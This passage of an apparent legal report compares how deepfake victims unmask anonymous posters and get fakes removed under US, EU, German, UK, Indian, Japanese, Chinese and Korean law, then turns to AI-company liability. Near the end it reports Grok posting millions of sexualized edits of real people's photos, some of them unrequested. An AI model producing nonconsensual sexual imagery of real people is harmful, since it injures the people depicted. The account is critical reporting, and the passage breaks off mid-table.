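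The court numbers its petitions, which allows a rough estimate of how many people use the procedure. The 2023 Twitter petition was number 10015, and the last of those four cases began as number 12708 of 2025, which the court decided on October 2. If the series restarts at 10001 each January, as the low 2023 number suggests, the court had received about 2,700 petitions in the 2025 series by that autumn. This estimate excludes any other series and all other courts. Many of the petitioners aren't victims of impersonation. Number 12708, for example, came from a company that accused a BitTorrent user of sharing seven of its videos.

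### Germany's current law and its draft replacement

German law requires online services to allow anonymous or pseudonymous use where this is feasible and reasonable. A victim of certain criminal offenses, including insult and defamation, can ask a regional court to let a service disclose an account's registration details. The victim pays the costs of the order. The registration details may be false, and the law doesn't clearly let the victim use them to obtain the internet provider's records. Lawyers often advise filing a criminal complaint as well, since a victim can usually ask to see the police file.

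Germany's justice ministry published a draft law on digital violence in April 2026, and KriPoZ's *Synopse GgdG* (2026) sets out its text. The draft would let one court rule on the platform and the internet provider together. Once the victim applied and there were enough signs of an offense, the court would order the platform to preserve the account's data and send it to the judge. The judge would then have the provider match the IP address to a customer and keep the result. The victim would see the data only if she won. If she lost, the companies would have to delete any data they had kept only for the case.

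This is close to the compromise that Congress could adopt in the NO FAKES bill, with immediate preservation and later disclosure. It goes further by protecting the provider's records as well as the platform's. The standard of proof is fairly modest. The victim would have to make the facts plausible, which German procedure lets her do with a sworn statement, and say that she intends to sue.

The poster gets more protection than in most American states. The platform would have to notify them of the case, send screenshots and a deadline for replying, and let them reply anonymously. The court would black out their details in its written decision. The hospital employee could answer the manager's false affidavit without hiring a lawyer, though describing the meeting would still be risky.

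Critics disagree about whether the draft goes too far or not far enough. The German Federal Bar, BRAK (2026), welcomed the disclosure and preservation rules but thought the requirements for disclosure were too strict. It also objected to storing everyone's IP addresses in advance and warned that victims would gain little unless courts had more capacity. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties group, stressed that some people can take part in online debate only if they are anonymous. It has proposed remedies that work when nobody can find the person responsible. Dobler (2026) reports in *Digitale Gewalt* that the government expects 3,810 additional proceedings a year.

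The bill is not yet law, as the Bundestag still has to vote on it. The cabinet adopted a revised version on October 7. Köver (2026) reports in *Fake-Accounts und Vergewaltigungsvideos sollen strafbar werden* that the revision added a right to have platforms delete unlawful content and an offense of running a fake account in someone else's name when this could seriously damage their reputation. Actress Collien Fernandes had pointed out that the April draft would not have covered fake profiles like the ones in her case. On November 20 the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, backed the bill in general but asked for tougher penalties. According to Köver (2026), in *Bundesrat will strengere Regeln für Smart Glasses*, it wants a maximum of five years in prison instead of two for making or sharing sexual deepfakes.

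### The *Russmedia* ruling

All of these procedures depend on someone having useful records. In *Russmedia*, the EU's Court of Justice required some websites to identify posters before publishing their content.

In August 2018, someone posted an advert on Russmedia's Romanian classifieds site that falsely claimed a woman offered sexual services and included her photographs and phone number, according to SCL's *ECJ rules online marketplaces are responsible for personal data in user ads* (2025). Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. Romanian courts disagreed about whether the company was only a host or had duties under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as Bird & Bird's *CJEU’s Russmedia decision* reports.

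The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on December 2, 2025 that the operator of an online marketplace shares responsibility for personal data in the adverts it publishes. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), the operator must identify adverts containing sensitive data before publication and verify that the advertiser is the person the data describe or has that person's explicit consent. Otherwise it generally has to refuse the advert. Sensitive data include information about someone's sex life, health or political opinions, even if it is false. The operator must also try to prevent other sites from copying the advert.

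The ruling could matter a lot for sexual deepfakes in classified adverts, because a site that follows it will have checked who placed the advert, though the victim may still need a court order to get the name. The GDPR lets people ask an organization where it got data about them, but the organization can take other people's rights into account when it responds.

It is less clear whether the ruling covers ordinary social media posts. The Court relied partly on Russmedia's terms of use, which let the company reuse adverts for its own purposes, and many social networks have similar terms. The law firm Reed Smith reads the ruling to mean that the EU Digital Services Act's limits on platform liability don't displace GDPR duties. But if every social network had to check identities whenever a post mentioned someone's politics, much ordinary political argument would require identification. That would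 give the Court, which was considering adverts, good reason not to extend the duty that far.

### Real-name rules in China and South Korea

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies to verify users' identities before providing internet access, phone numbers, messaging or services for publishing content. Users can usually still appear under a nickname. Since 2023, companies offering deepfake tools have also had to verify their users, a requirement separate from China's rules on labeling AI content. Chinese courts can order a platform to give a plaintiff the name and contact details of someone who has infringed her rights.

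A victim in China is therefore much less likely to be left with only a disposable email address for the poster, unless the poster used someone else's identity or a foreign service. The government, which punishes criticism, has access to the same records. A 2013 study of the microblogging site Weibo by Fu, Chan and Chau suggested that real-name registration might have stopped some people from writing about social and political subjects.

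South Korea provides better evidence on abuse because it introduced a real-name rule and then dropped it. From 2007 large websites had to verify users' identities before letting them post, and in 2009 the government extended the rule to sites with over 100,000 visitors a day. According to the country's communications regulator, the share of malicious comments fell only from 13.9% to 13.0%, and a before-and-after comparison can't show that the law caused the drop. Cho, Kim and Acquisti (2012) found a clearer reduction in abusive language overall, so the law may have had some effect on how people wrote.

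The Constitutional Court struck the rule down unanimously in August 2012. It saw no evidence of a meaningful fall in illegal posts. Users had moved to foreign sites, and Google had turned off uploads on the Korean version of YouTube rather than check identities. Stored identity data were also a target for hackers, who took the details of about 35 million users from a single Korean company in 2011. These objections apply to the tiered system that Khachaturov and colleagues propose, although it would check fewer people.

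### India's mixture

India's High Courts grant orders against unnamed defendants, and these often require platforms to disclose subscriber details when they remove the content. Verdictum's *Delhi High Court Orders Takedown Of Deepfake Porn Targeting Influencer* describes an interim order that required social media platforms and pornographic websites to remove sexual deepfakes of an influencer, and required Meta and X to disclose the offenders' details. The judge applies much the same test as an American court does for a temporary injunction, and that test has no part specifically about anonymous speech.

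Courts can do this without hearing the other side. According to the law firm King, Stubb & Kasiva, a film star's son obtained such an order in January 2026 against known and unknown defendants over fakes that included a full-length AI-generated film starring him. In another case that month, the plaintiffs asked to submit sexual deepfakes of themselves on a USB drive in a sealed envelope (Delhi High Court, 2026).

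In a 2025 suit, lawyers for Ankur Warikoo, an entrepreneur with a large online following, told the Delhi High Court that he also appears in videos on other people's accounts, with his permission. Viewers who see a fake of him on an unfamiliar account therefore have no particular reason to be suspicious.

The government amended India's IT Rules, which set conditions for platforms' legal immunity, on February 10, 2026. The changes took effect ten days later, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content, takedown timelines reduced* (2026). They cover audio and visual material that someone has created or altered by computer so that it looks real, with exceptions for routine editing. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* summarizes the main duties:

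- Companies must label synthetic media prominently and, where technically feasible, embed provenance data with a unique identifier. They may not let users remove either.
- Large social networks must ask users whether a post is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label it.
- Platforms have three hours to remove unlawful content after a court or government order, down from 36. For complaints about nudity or impersonation, including altered images, they have two hours instead of 24.
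- Platforms must resolve most other complaints within seven days, down from 15.
- AI tools must try to block unlawful output, such as nonconsensual intimate imagery.

Services that provide tools for making or sharing synthetic media must also warn users about the consequences of misuse. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules* (2026) lists disclosure of the user's identity to the victim "in accordance with applicable law" as one consequence. SCC Online's *IT Rules 2026 AI and intermediary compliance* (2026) similarly describes disclosure that the law requires.

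That wording seems to leave the need for a court order unchanged. A platform could read the wording as permission to give a victim the user's name without an order, which would be easier than any American procedure, including the NO FAKES subpoena. But a platform that disclosed the wrong person's details could face a claim, so a cautious platform will probably still require an order. The rules don't specify how the user could object before disclosure.

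### The principal in England, Japan and India

In England, the principal would start with a section 5 notice. If the poster ignored it, the video would come down in under two weeks, but she still wouldn't know who posted it. She would then need a Norwich Pharmacal order against the platform, and probably another against the internet provider. Since 2022, English judges have been able to let applicants serve these claims on companies abroad. She would have one year to sue for defamation and would have to show that the video caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm to her reputation. She wouldn't have to prove the video is fake, because English law makes the poster prove that a defamatory statement is true.

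In Japan, she could trace the account to a subscriber's name through one set of proceedings. She would need more than a bare denial, because the court would require that nothing suggest the video is genuine. The independent evidence she would gather for an American judge would help here too. If the platform objected, disclosure could take a year longer.

In India, the platform would have to act on a victim's impersonation complaint within two hours. Getting the poster's name would be fast but expensive. The Delhi High Court hears civil suits worth over 20 million rupees (more than $200,000), and filing fees rise with the size of the claim. She could use a cheaper district court, but most of the well-known deepfake orders come from High Court cases brought by celebrities' lawyers.

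| | Time to a name, if nobody objects | Main cost | Poster's chance to object first |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Probably a few months, with two orders | Her lawyers, the platform's and the provider's | Only if the platform passes on the complaint or the judge asks it to |
| Japan | Perhaps two to four months | Her lawyers; the court fee is tiny | Yes, through the provider, which decides whether to fight |
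| India | Days or weeks for the platform's records | Her lawyers and, in a High Court, a substantial filing fee | Often none; they can ask the court to lift the order afterward |

The times are estimates, and in all three countries she could still end up with a false name or a VPN's address.

India's procedure would be the most dangerous for the hospital employee. A judge who hears only the manager's side has little reason to doubt that the recording is a clone, and the platform may have disclosed the employee's details before anyone contests that claim. In Japan, the employee could tell the provider that the meeting took place, which might stop disclosure if the provider passed this on. In England, the manager would have to persuade a judge that unmasking the employee was proportionate, but the employee might never learn about the hearing.

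## Duties and liability of platforms that host fakes

If the principal never learns who runs the account, she can still ask the platform to remove the video. The platform may agree, since large platforms generally prohibit deceptive impersonation. American law rarely forces a platform to remove a fake unless it is sexual. European and British law require more of platforms, though a non-sexual fake like hers is a hard case there too.

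### What Section 230 blocks

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 to override a New York ruling that the online service Prodigy was the publisher of its users' posts because it moderated them.

Courts took their broad reading of the statute from *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone anonymously posted an advert on an AOL bulletin board for T-shirts joking about the attack, with instructions to call "Ken" at the number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with it. AOL removed the advert after he complained, but new ones appeared, and at the peak he received an abusive call about every two minutes.

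Zeran sued AOL for being too slow to take down the posts. He relied on the traditional rule for booksellers and newsstands, which are liable for a libel only if they know or should know about it. AOL had known since his first complaint. The federal appeals court held that Section 230 bars this kind of liability too. It reasoned that if a service could be liable for leaving a post up but not for taking it down, it would remove anything anyone complained about. So even if the principal sends the platform proof that the video is fake and the platform ignores her, she has no defamation claim against it.

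Zeran never sued the person who placed the adverts. He said nobody could identify that person because AOL had kept poor records, an issue the court did not consider.

A judgment against the poster may not force the platform to remove a fake either. In *Hassell v. Bird*, the California Supreme Court voted four to three to free Yelp from an order to remove a former client's reviews of a lawyer. Three justices in the majority thought the lawyer had left Yelp out of her suit to get around Section 230. The fourth, Justice Leondra Kruger, emphasized that courts can't normally bind a company that has had no chance to defend itself, a rule that would survive even if Congress repealed Section 230. Platforms often remove posts voluntarily once a court has found the posts unlawful, so showing them a judgment can still help.

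### Claims that get past it

Courts have mostly held that Section 230's exception for federal criminal law applies only to prosecutions, so a victim can't use it to sue a platform. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that a platform could in principle face charges under the Act for knowingly publishing a forged intimate image. The Act's defense for companies that merely provide a connection doesn't seem to cover a company that controls the site where the image appeared.

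The second exception is for intellectual property law, and federal appeals courts disagree about its scope. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, limits the exception to federal law. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, held in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) that it also includes a state right of publicity. Karen Hepp, a television newscaster, had found her photograph in a dating advert on Facebook. A celebrity whose face is cloned to sell a product might therefore be able to sue the host in Pennsylvania but not in California. The principal has no such claim, because nobody used her face to sell anything.

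A platform can also be liable for breaking its own promises. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a man had posted fake profiles of his former girlfriend with nude photographs. A Yahoo employee promised her that she would personally have the profiles removed, but nothing happened for about two months. The Ninth Circuit threw out her negligence claim but let her sue over the broken promise. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), the same court let users sue an anonymous messaging app that had said it would reveal the identities of bullies and allegedly never did. If someone at the platform promises the principal that the video will come down, the principal should get that in writing.

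She might also argue that the platform recommended the video to parents who hadn't searched for it. The Third Circuit ruled in 2024 that TikTok's recommendations are its own speech, which Section 230 does not protect, while the Fourth Circuit reached roughly the opposite result in a case against Meta in 2025. Even in the Third Circuit, she would have to prove that the platform was at fault.

Section 230 has also become less useful for ending cases early. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's appeal in a suit that state attorneys general filed in 2023 over features they say harm children, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026). The court held that Section 230 is a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit, Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reported. A platform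 that fails to get a case dismissed must now usually litigate the whole case before appealing.

Cope (2026), writing for EFF in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objected that the Ninth Circuit's ruling exposes services of every size to long and costly suits. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) called it the latest of several rulings that have weakened Section 230. The ruling gives victims no new claim, though, and a judge would probably still dismiss the principal's defamation suit against the platform at the start.

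### The removal duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) punishes people who publish nonconsensual sexual images and gave platforms until May 19, 2026, to set up a process for removing them.

The duty under the Take It Down Act applies to websites, apps and online services that are open to the public and that either mainly offer a forum for users' content or publish nonconsensual intimate imagery as a regular part of their business. The Act excludes internet providers, email, and sites that mostly choose their own content and only add a comment section. According to IAPP's *Take It Down Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement*, the test seems to apply to each service separately, so a company whose main business is something else could be covered for its one photo-sharing app. A search engine doesn't clearly fit either description, even though people may find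 the image through its results.

The person shown, or someone she authorizes, must send a written request containing

- a physical or electronic signature
- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that it was published without her consent, with any relevant details
- contact information

A person requesting removal doesn't have to swear to anything under penalty of perjury or show that she has tried to contact the poster. She also doesn't need an account on the platform, according to business guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the removal rules.

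The platform must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. In the same period it must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove known identical copies. The law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) points out that nobody yet knows what counts as reasonable. "Identical" may not include cropped or recompressed copies, although perceptual hashing, which compares how images look, can often catch them. The FTC's guidance suggests that platforms use hashing to stop removed images from returning and share the hashes with StopNCII.org, a service that helps other platforms block the same files. The Act doesn't require either, so if the image reappears a month later, the victim may have to send another request.

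The removal duty probably covers deepfakes, but this isn't completely certain. The criminal part of the Act has separate offenses for "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", but the removal part mentions only the former. The Congressional Research Service explains that a court might therefore conclude that Congress left forgeries out. However, the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, and that definition applies to the whole Act, which would be odd if the removal duty had nothing to do with forgeries. The FTC tells platforms that the duty covers both.

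Platforms might also raise Section 230 as a defense, since the Act doesn't specify how the two laws interact. The FTC could answer that the newer law overrides the older one where they conflict. That argument looks strong, because otherwise the removal duty would have almost no effect.

A platform that doesn't reasonably comply faces civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. If the FTC counted each ignored request as one violation, a hundred could cost the platform $5.3 million. Victims get none of this money. They can't sue under the removal part of the Act, but they can complain to the FTC.

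### Enforcement since May 2026

In the week before the deadline, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, Snapchat, Reddit and X. On May 19 the FTC (2026) opened a website, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, where people can report platforms that ignore requests or provide no way to make them. The next day the FTC (2026) sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn photos of clothed people into fake nudes.

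The FTC's letter said that staff had found potential violations, including the lack of a removal process, but had made no formal determination. It gave each company 48 hours to contact the agency about its plans. These companies were a sensible choice because it is easy to check whether a site has a removal process. But a company that only generates images could argue that it isn't a covered platform because it doesn't host them.

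No FTC case against a platform under the removal rules seems to have become public by early December 2026. The agency doesn't appear to have published complaint figures either, so outsiders can't tell how many victims have used the process or how often platforms met the deadline. Prosecutors have acted more publicly. The Justice Department's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026) announced in October that the authorities had seized two more websites over child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate imagery. Seizure suits sites that exist to publish abuse, because their operators are unlikely to respond to a warning letter.

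### Wrongful removal

The most serious criticism of the Act is that the removal duty reaches lawful images and gives the person who posted them no way to object. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the removal part may cover more content than the criminal part. The statute's wording supports this, since the removal part has none of the limits that apply to a prosecution over an image of an adult, such as the exceptions for matters of public concern and for what the person voluntarily exposed in public. A news photograph of a naked protester could qualify for removal if the protester hadn't agreed to its publication.

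Platforms also have little reason to examine a doubtful request. The Act protects them from claims over a good-faith removal, even if the image turns out to be lawful, but Reed Smith's *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down* warns that a single complaint showing a valid request and an image still online is enough to prove a violation. The judges in *Zeran* worried about this imbalance. The TAKE IT DOWN Act also lacks two safeguards found in copyright law, counter-notices and the right to sue over knowingly false claims. Critics also recall that President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he planned to use the law because of how people treated him online.

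Experience with copyright notices suggests that the worry about invalid takedown requests is reasonable. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) examined a large sample of mostly automated notices and found reasons to doubt the validity of nearly 30% of them. Those notices came largely from companies sending them in bulk, so the figure may not apply to people reporting images of themselves.

Supporters of the Act point to how slowly platforms acted without a legal duty. Senator Ted Cruz, who sponsored it, often cites Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose fake nudes stayed on Snapchat for about nine months until his office contacted the company. In a 2024 experiment, University of Michigan researchers led by Li Qiwei posted 50 AI-generated nudes on X. They reported half as copyright infringements, and X removed all of those within about a day. They reported the other half under X's own policy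 on nonconsensual nudity, and all were still online three weeks later. The sample was small and covered one platform, but it suggests that platforms respond to legal risk much faster than to their own rules.

Supporters can also say that the category is narrow and easy to recognize. A moderator can see that a video of a politician giving a speech isn't intimate, so the Act is a poor tool for removing ordinary criticism. Consent is harder to judge, and an adult performer could have her own work removed because someone falsely claims to appear in it or to represent her. Congress could reduce that risk without slowing removal by letting posters contest the decision afterward and keep their names from the person who complained.

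### *Kohls v. Bonta* and state removal laws

The Take It Down Act doesn't cover the principal's video because the video isn't sexual. *Everything You Need to Know About the Take It Down Act*, a guide from C.A. Goldberg, a law firm that represents victims, lists the images covered, and all of them involve nudity or sexual acts. A state could try to fill that gap, as California did for elections, but California's result is discouraging.

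In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, a YouTuber, posted a video, labeled as parody, in which an AI version of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her presidential campaign. California Governor Gavin Newsom condemned it and in September signed two laws on deceptive election content. Kohls challenged them within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), published by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. AB 2839 targeted people who distributed such content. AB 2655 required large platforms to let people report it and to remove or label it around elections. X Corp., the video site Rumble and the satirical site The Babylon Bee also sued.

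Judge John Mendez struck down the two laws for different reasons. On August 5, 2025, he ruled that Section 230, a federal statute, preempted, or overrode, all of AB 2655. Because that was enough to strike down the law, he didn't decide whether it also violated the First Amendment. *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) bars the state from enforcing the law against X and Rumble.

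Mendez issued his First Amendment ruling, on AB 2839, later that month. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), he accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but held that the law went much further than necessary. It penalized fakes likely to harm a candidate's prospects but not fakes that helped one. It covered content merely "reasonably likely" to do harm, whereas defamation law deals with actual damage to reputation, and it allowed any recipient to sue. Satirists could escape liability only by adding a disclaimer in a required format, which Kohls's lawyers said would have been too large to fit on his videos. Mendez also found the law unconstitutionally vague.

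California appealed in September 2025. The state had argued that the law targeted unprotected lies that cause "specific tangible harms", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. X answered in March 2026 that Section 230 protects every decision about whether to remove users' posts, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled yet.

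A trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning on AB 2655 would be hard to limit to elections. A state law requiring platforms to remove fake videos of school principals would also penalize a host for leaving up what someone else posted. California could write such a law much more narrowly than AB 2655 and still lose on Section 230. A narrower version of AB 2839 would have better prospects because that law mainly targeted speakers, but the principal would still have to identify the anonymous speaker.

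### The EU's Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to nearly all online services since February 2024, a host isn't liable for what users post as long as it doesn't know the content is illegal and acts quickly once it does. The court in *Zeran* rejected a similar approach. Content is illegal under the Act if it violates EU law or a member state's law, which can include laws against defamation and misuse of someone's image.

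Anyone can send the platform a notice with the exact location of the content, the reasons it is illegal, a name and email address, and a good-faith statement. The platform must decide in a timely and objective way, but the Act sets no fixed deadline. The notice counts as knowledge only if a careful company could recognize the illegality without a detailed legal examination. If the principal claimed only that the video is fake, the platform would be in the same position as a judge with a bare denial. A notice that included the source footage and a colleague's statement would be harder to ignore.

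If the platform removes the video, it must give the poster its reasons, and it can name the person who complained only if that is strictly necessary. The poster has at least six months to appeal to the platform for free and can then go to an independent dispute body. The principal has the same options if the platform refuses her request. Small companies are exempt from the appeal rules. Platforms must also temporarily stop processing notices from people who often send plainly unfounded ones.

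These rules would protect the hospital employee better than any provision of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. If the manager reported the genuine recording as a clone, the employee would learn why the platform had removed it and could contest the decision from the same anonymous account.

The Digital Services Act also regulates orders that require a platform to supply information about a user. Courts' power to issue these orders comes from national laws such as Germany's, not from the Act. An order must explain why the authority needs the information, and it can cover only information the platform already collects to run its service. The platform must tell the user about the order by the time it complies.

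Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. Its first such fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, was partly for selling blue checkmarks that misled users about which accounts were authentic. Such cases may make impersonation harder in general, but they don't get an individual video removed. Victims can ask a national court to order that. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice allowed national courts to order the removal of identical copies and close equivalents of a defamatory post.

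### The UK's Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 mainly regulates how platforms run their systems. Since March 2025, platforms have had to assess the risk of illegal content and take it down swiftly once they know about it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but it does not rule on individual complaints. In February 2026 the government announced plans for a 48-hour deadline for removing intimate images, similar to the American one.

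"Illegal content" in this Act means content that amounts to a criminal offense, such as a sexual deepfake shared without consent. Defamation isn't a criminal offense, so the principal would need to rely on the offense of false communications, which the same Act created. A person commits it by sending a message they know to be false, without a reasonable excuse, intending to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm to a person likely to see it. The maker of her video may well have committed this offense, but the platform has to judge that from what it can see, and it can infer little about intent from an account named "School Watch". The notice procedure in the Defamation Act 2013 is more promising for her.

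| | Fakes covered | Deadline | If the platform refuses | Poster's chance to contest removal | The principal's video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Sexual | 48 hours | Complaint to the FTC | None in the Act | Not covered |
| Digital Services Act | Anything illegal under EU or national law | "Timely" | Appeal, dispute body or court | Reasons and a free appeal | Covered if unlawful under national law |
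| Online Safety Act | Anything amounting to a crime | "Swiftly" | Complaint to the platform; Ofcom can investigate its systems | Complaint to the platform | Covered only if posting it was probably a crime |

### What removal leaves

Removing the video keeps new viewers from seeing it on that platform. It doesn't affect copies that people have downloaded or posted elsewhere, and the principal would still have to convince parents who saw the video that she never said those words.

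Removal can also make the poster harder to find. The removal provisions of the TAKE IT DOWN Act don't require a platform to keep any information about the account. A platform that deletes the post and closes the account has complied with them, and may then erase the login records on its usual schedule. Orrick advises companies to keep records of requests and to collect post IDs and user handles, but mainly to prove compliance and find copies. It also recommends telling the poster about the decision, which is fair to someone wrongly accused but also warns a guilty poster.

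Since 2024, Congress has required services that report child exploitation material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children to preserve it for a year. A similar duty for platforms that host fakes could begin with a removal request and cover only the records of the account that posted the fake. It would cost platforms little and let a court decide whether to disclose the records.

Until then, victims have to preserve what they can before they ask for removal. WAKA's *The “Take It Down Act” goes into effect*, a local television report, relays experts' advice to take screenshots and save usernames. The web address, the date and time, and the accounts that reposted the fake are also worth recording. If the person shown is under 18, however, saving a sexual image could be a crime, so it is safer to record the address and username and contact the police or NCMEC. A lawyer can send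 the preservation request at the same time as the removal request. The FTC tells platforms to give each removal request a number, which would later help show which image the platform removed and when.

### Proposals to narrow Section 230

The NO FAKES bill would sidestep Section 230, but other proposals would change the statute itself. Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced the broadest of these in December 2025. It would repeal Section 230 after two years, giving Congress that time to agree on a replacement.

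The Deepfake Liability Act, which Representatives Celeste Maloy and Jake Auchincloss introduced the same month, is more targeted. It would make Section 230 protection depend on whether a platform takes reasonable care to deal with cyberstalking, intimate privacy violations and digital forgeries. A 2024 bill with the same approach listed keeping the data victims need for legal proceedings as one of a platform's duties, which would have addressed the weakness in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Neither bill has become law.

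The FTC is considering a smaller step that doesn't depend on Congress. In September 2026, according to Newsroom America, it asked for public comment on whether to update its rule against impersonating businesses and government, because the way platforms optimize advertising may spread impersonation scams. An update could help people whose cloned faces appear in fraudulent adverts, but not the principal, whose video isn't an advert.

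If Congress repealed Section 230, she would still have to prove that the platform was at fault. Her complaint would help her do so, as Zeran hoped his would, because a platform that ignored good evidence of a fake could hardly say it didn't know. Most platforms would probably remove the video rather than risk a trial. They would probably also remove the hospital employee's genuine recording when the manager complained, since few moderators could tell which complaint was true.

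Congress has narrowed the statute once before, in 2018, when it removed protection for some claims about sex trafficking. Craigslist closed its personal ads section within days, saying it couldn't risk its other services. Three years later, the Government Accountability Office found that prosecutors had used the 2018 law's new criminal offense only once, partly because they already had other charges available.

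## Liability of companies whose AI tools make fakes

The platform hosting the fake video of the principal didn't make it, but the AI company's tool generated her moving face and voice. Section 230 protects companies from liability only for content that someone else provided, and American courts haven't settled whether an AI-generated image meets that condition.

### Material contribution

Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information. An image can therefore have two providers, the user and the company whose AI tool made it, and Section 230 does not protect the company for content it helped to create.

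The leading explanation of "development" is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, a 2008 decision by the Ninth Circuit. The website matched people renting out spare rooms with people looking for one. It required subscribers to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to choose preferences on the same subjects from menus. Housing groups sued for discrimination. The court held that Section 230 did not protect the site for these answers, because the site had written the questions, required the answers and used them to decide which listings each person saw. Section 230 did protect the site for what subscribers wrote in an open comment box.

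Under the court's test, a service helps to develop content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. An editor who corrects the spelling in a user's post keeps the protection, but one who deletes the word "not" from a sentence saying that someone did not steal an artwork loses it. A company that loses the protection isn't necessarily liable. Four years later, the same court decided that Roommates.com hadn't broken housing law.

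If someone uploads a lawful photograph of a nurse in her uniform and asks a generator to remove her clothes, the software draws the naked body that makes the result unlawful. This looks a lot like an editor making a lawful sentence defamatory by deleting the word "not". AI companies may answer that their products only "remix" existing information. An article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, argues that this defense should fail if the false information did not exist before the AI produced it.

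The company's better argument is that the user chose both the victim and the wrongful act. The *Roommates.com* court said that an ordinary search engine doesn't contribute to discrimination when someone searches for a "white roommate", because it handles every search the same way. Similarly, a generator without added filters handles a request for a nude much as it handles a request for a sunset.

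A company's liability may depend on how much of the content the user asked for. If the maker of the principal's video typed out the insults, the generator supplied only her face and voice, although these make viewers think she said them. If the maker typed "make her say something offensive about parents", the generator wrote the insults too. A company is in the weakest position when its tool adds something unlawful that nobody requested. According to Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), a reporter asked Grok for images of Taylor Swift in August 2025 without asking for nudity and received topless videos.

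The few rulings so far come from trial judges and concern platforms that use AI, not companies that sell image generators. Crowell & Moring contrasts *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which X kept its protection even though it used AI to moderate posts, with two cases about adverts on Meta's services. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), an Australian businessman sued over scam adverts that used his likeness, and the judge declined to dismiss the case because Meta's own software might have contributed to the adverts. In *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), which concerned Meta's generative tools, the judge also declined to dismiss the case. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter think *Bouck* could let a plaintiff treat a platform as the creator of a false advert just by showing that the platform's AI tool generated it. But the judge in *Bouck* had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and the facts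 may turn out differently.

Congress could settle whether AI companies are immune from liability for what their systems generate. A Senate bill would have made clear that they are not, but Ted Cruz objected and blocked it (Fortune, 2025).

### The Grok images

Grok could make sexual images well before the episode that led to most of the lawsuits. xAI launched its image and video generator, Grok Imagine, in August 2025 with a "spicy" mode. On December 24, 2025, xAI let every X user edit pictures by tagging Grok in a post. Grok's account posted the result as a public reply, and users soon asked it to undress women whose photographs they had found on the site.

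Over nine days from late December into January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images. The New York Times estimated that at least 41% were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, used a statistical model to estimate that 65% of the images Grok posted over 11 days, or about three million, showed sexualized people of any kind, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The longer period explains part of the difference. Neither estimate measures how many images were nonconsensual, since a picture alone doesn't show whether the person agreed to it.

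xAI limited the feature to paying subscribers on January 8, 2026. Researchers estimated the next day that Grok was still making 1,500 such deepfakes an hour. A week later the company announced that Grok would stop editing photos of real people into revealing poses or clothing, but only in some places. On January 16 California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Attorney General investigation into xAI* (2026), and a week after that 35 attorneys general wrote to demand stronger safeguards (Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026)).

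### The California class action

On January 23 a South Carolina woman filed a proposed class action in federal court in California. On January 2 she had posted a photograph of herself fully clothed. The next morning she found that Grok had publicly posted an altered version that showed her in a revealing bikini. She reported it several times a day, and X removed it on the third day, after more than a hundred people had seen it. She missed about five hours of work without pay.

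The intimate imagery statutes, section 6851 and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, probably wouldn't cover her image, because a bikini picture contains no nudity or sexual conduct. Plaintiffs like her need other claims, and she relies mainly on older law.

| Claim | Her argument | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | xAI released Grok without safeguards that competitors use | Product liability law mostly deals with physical injury |
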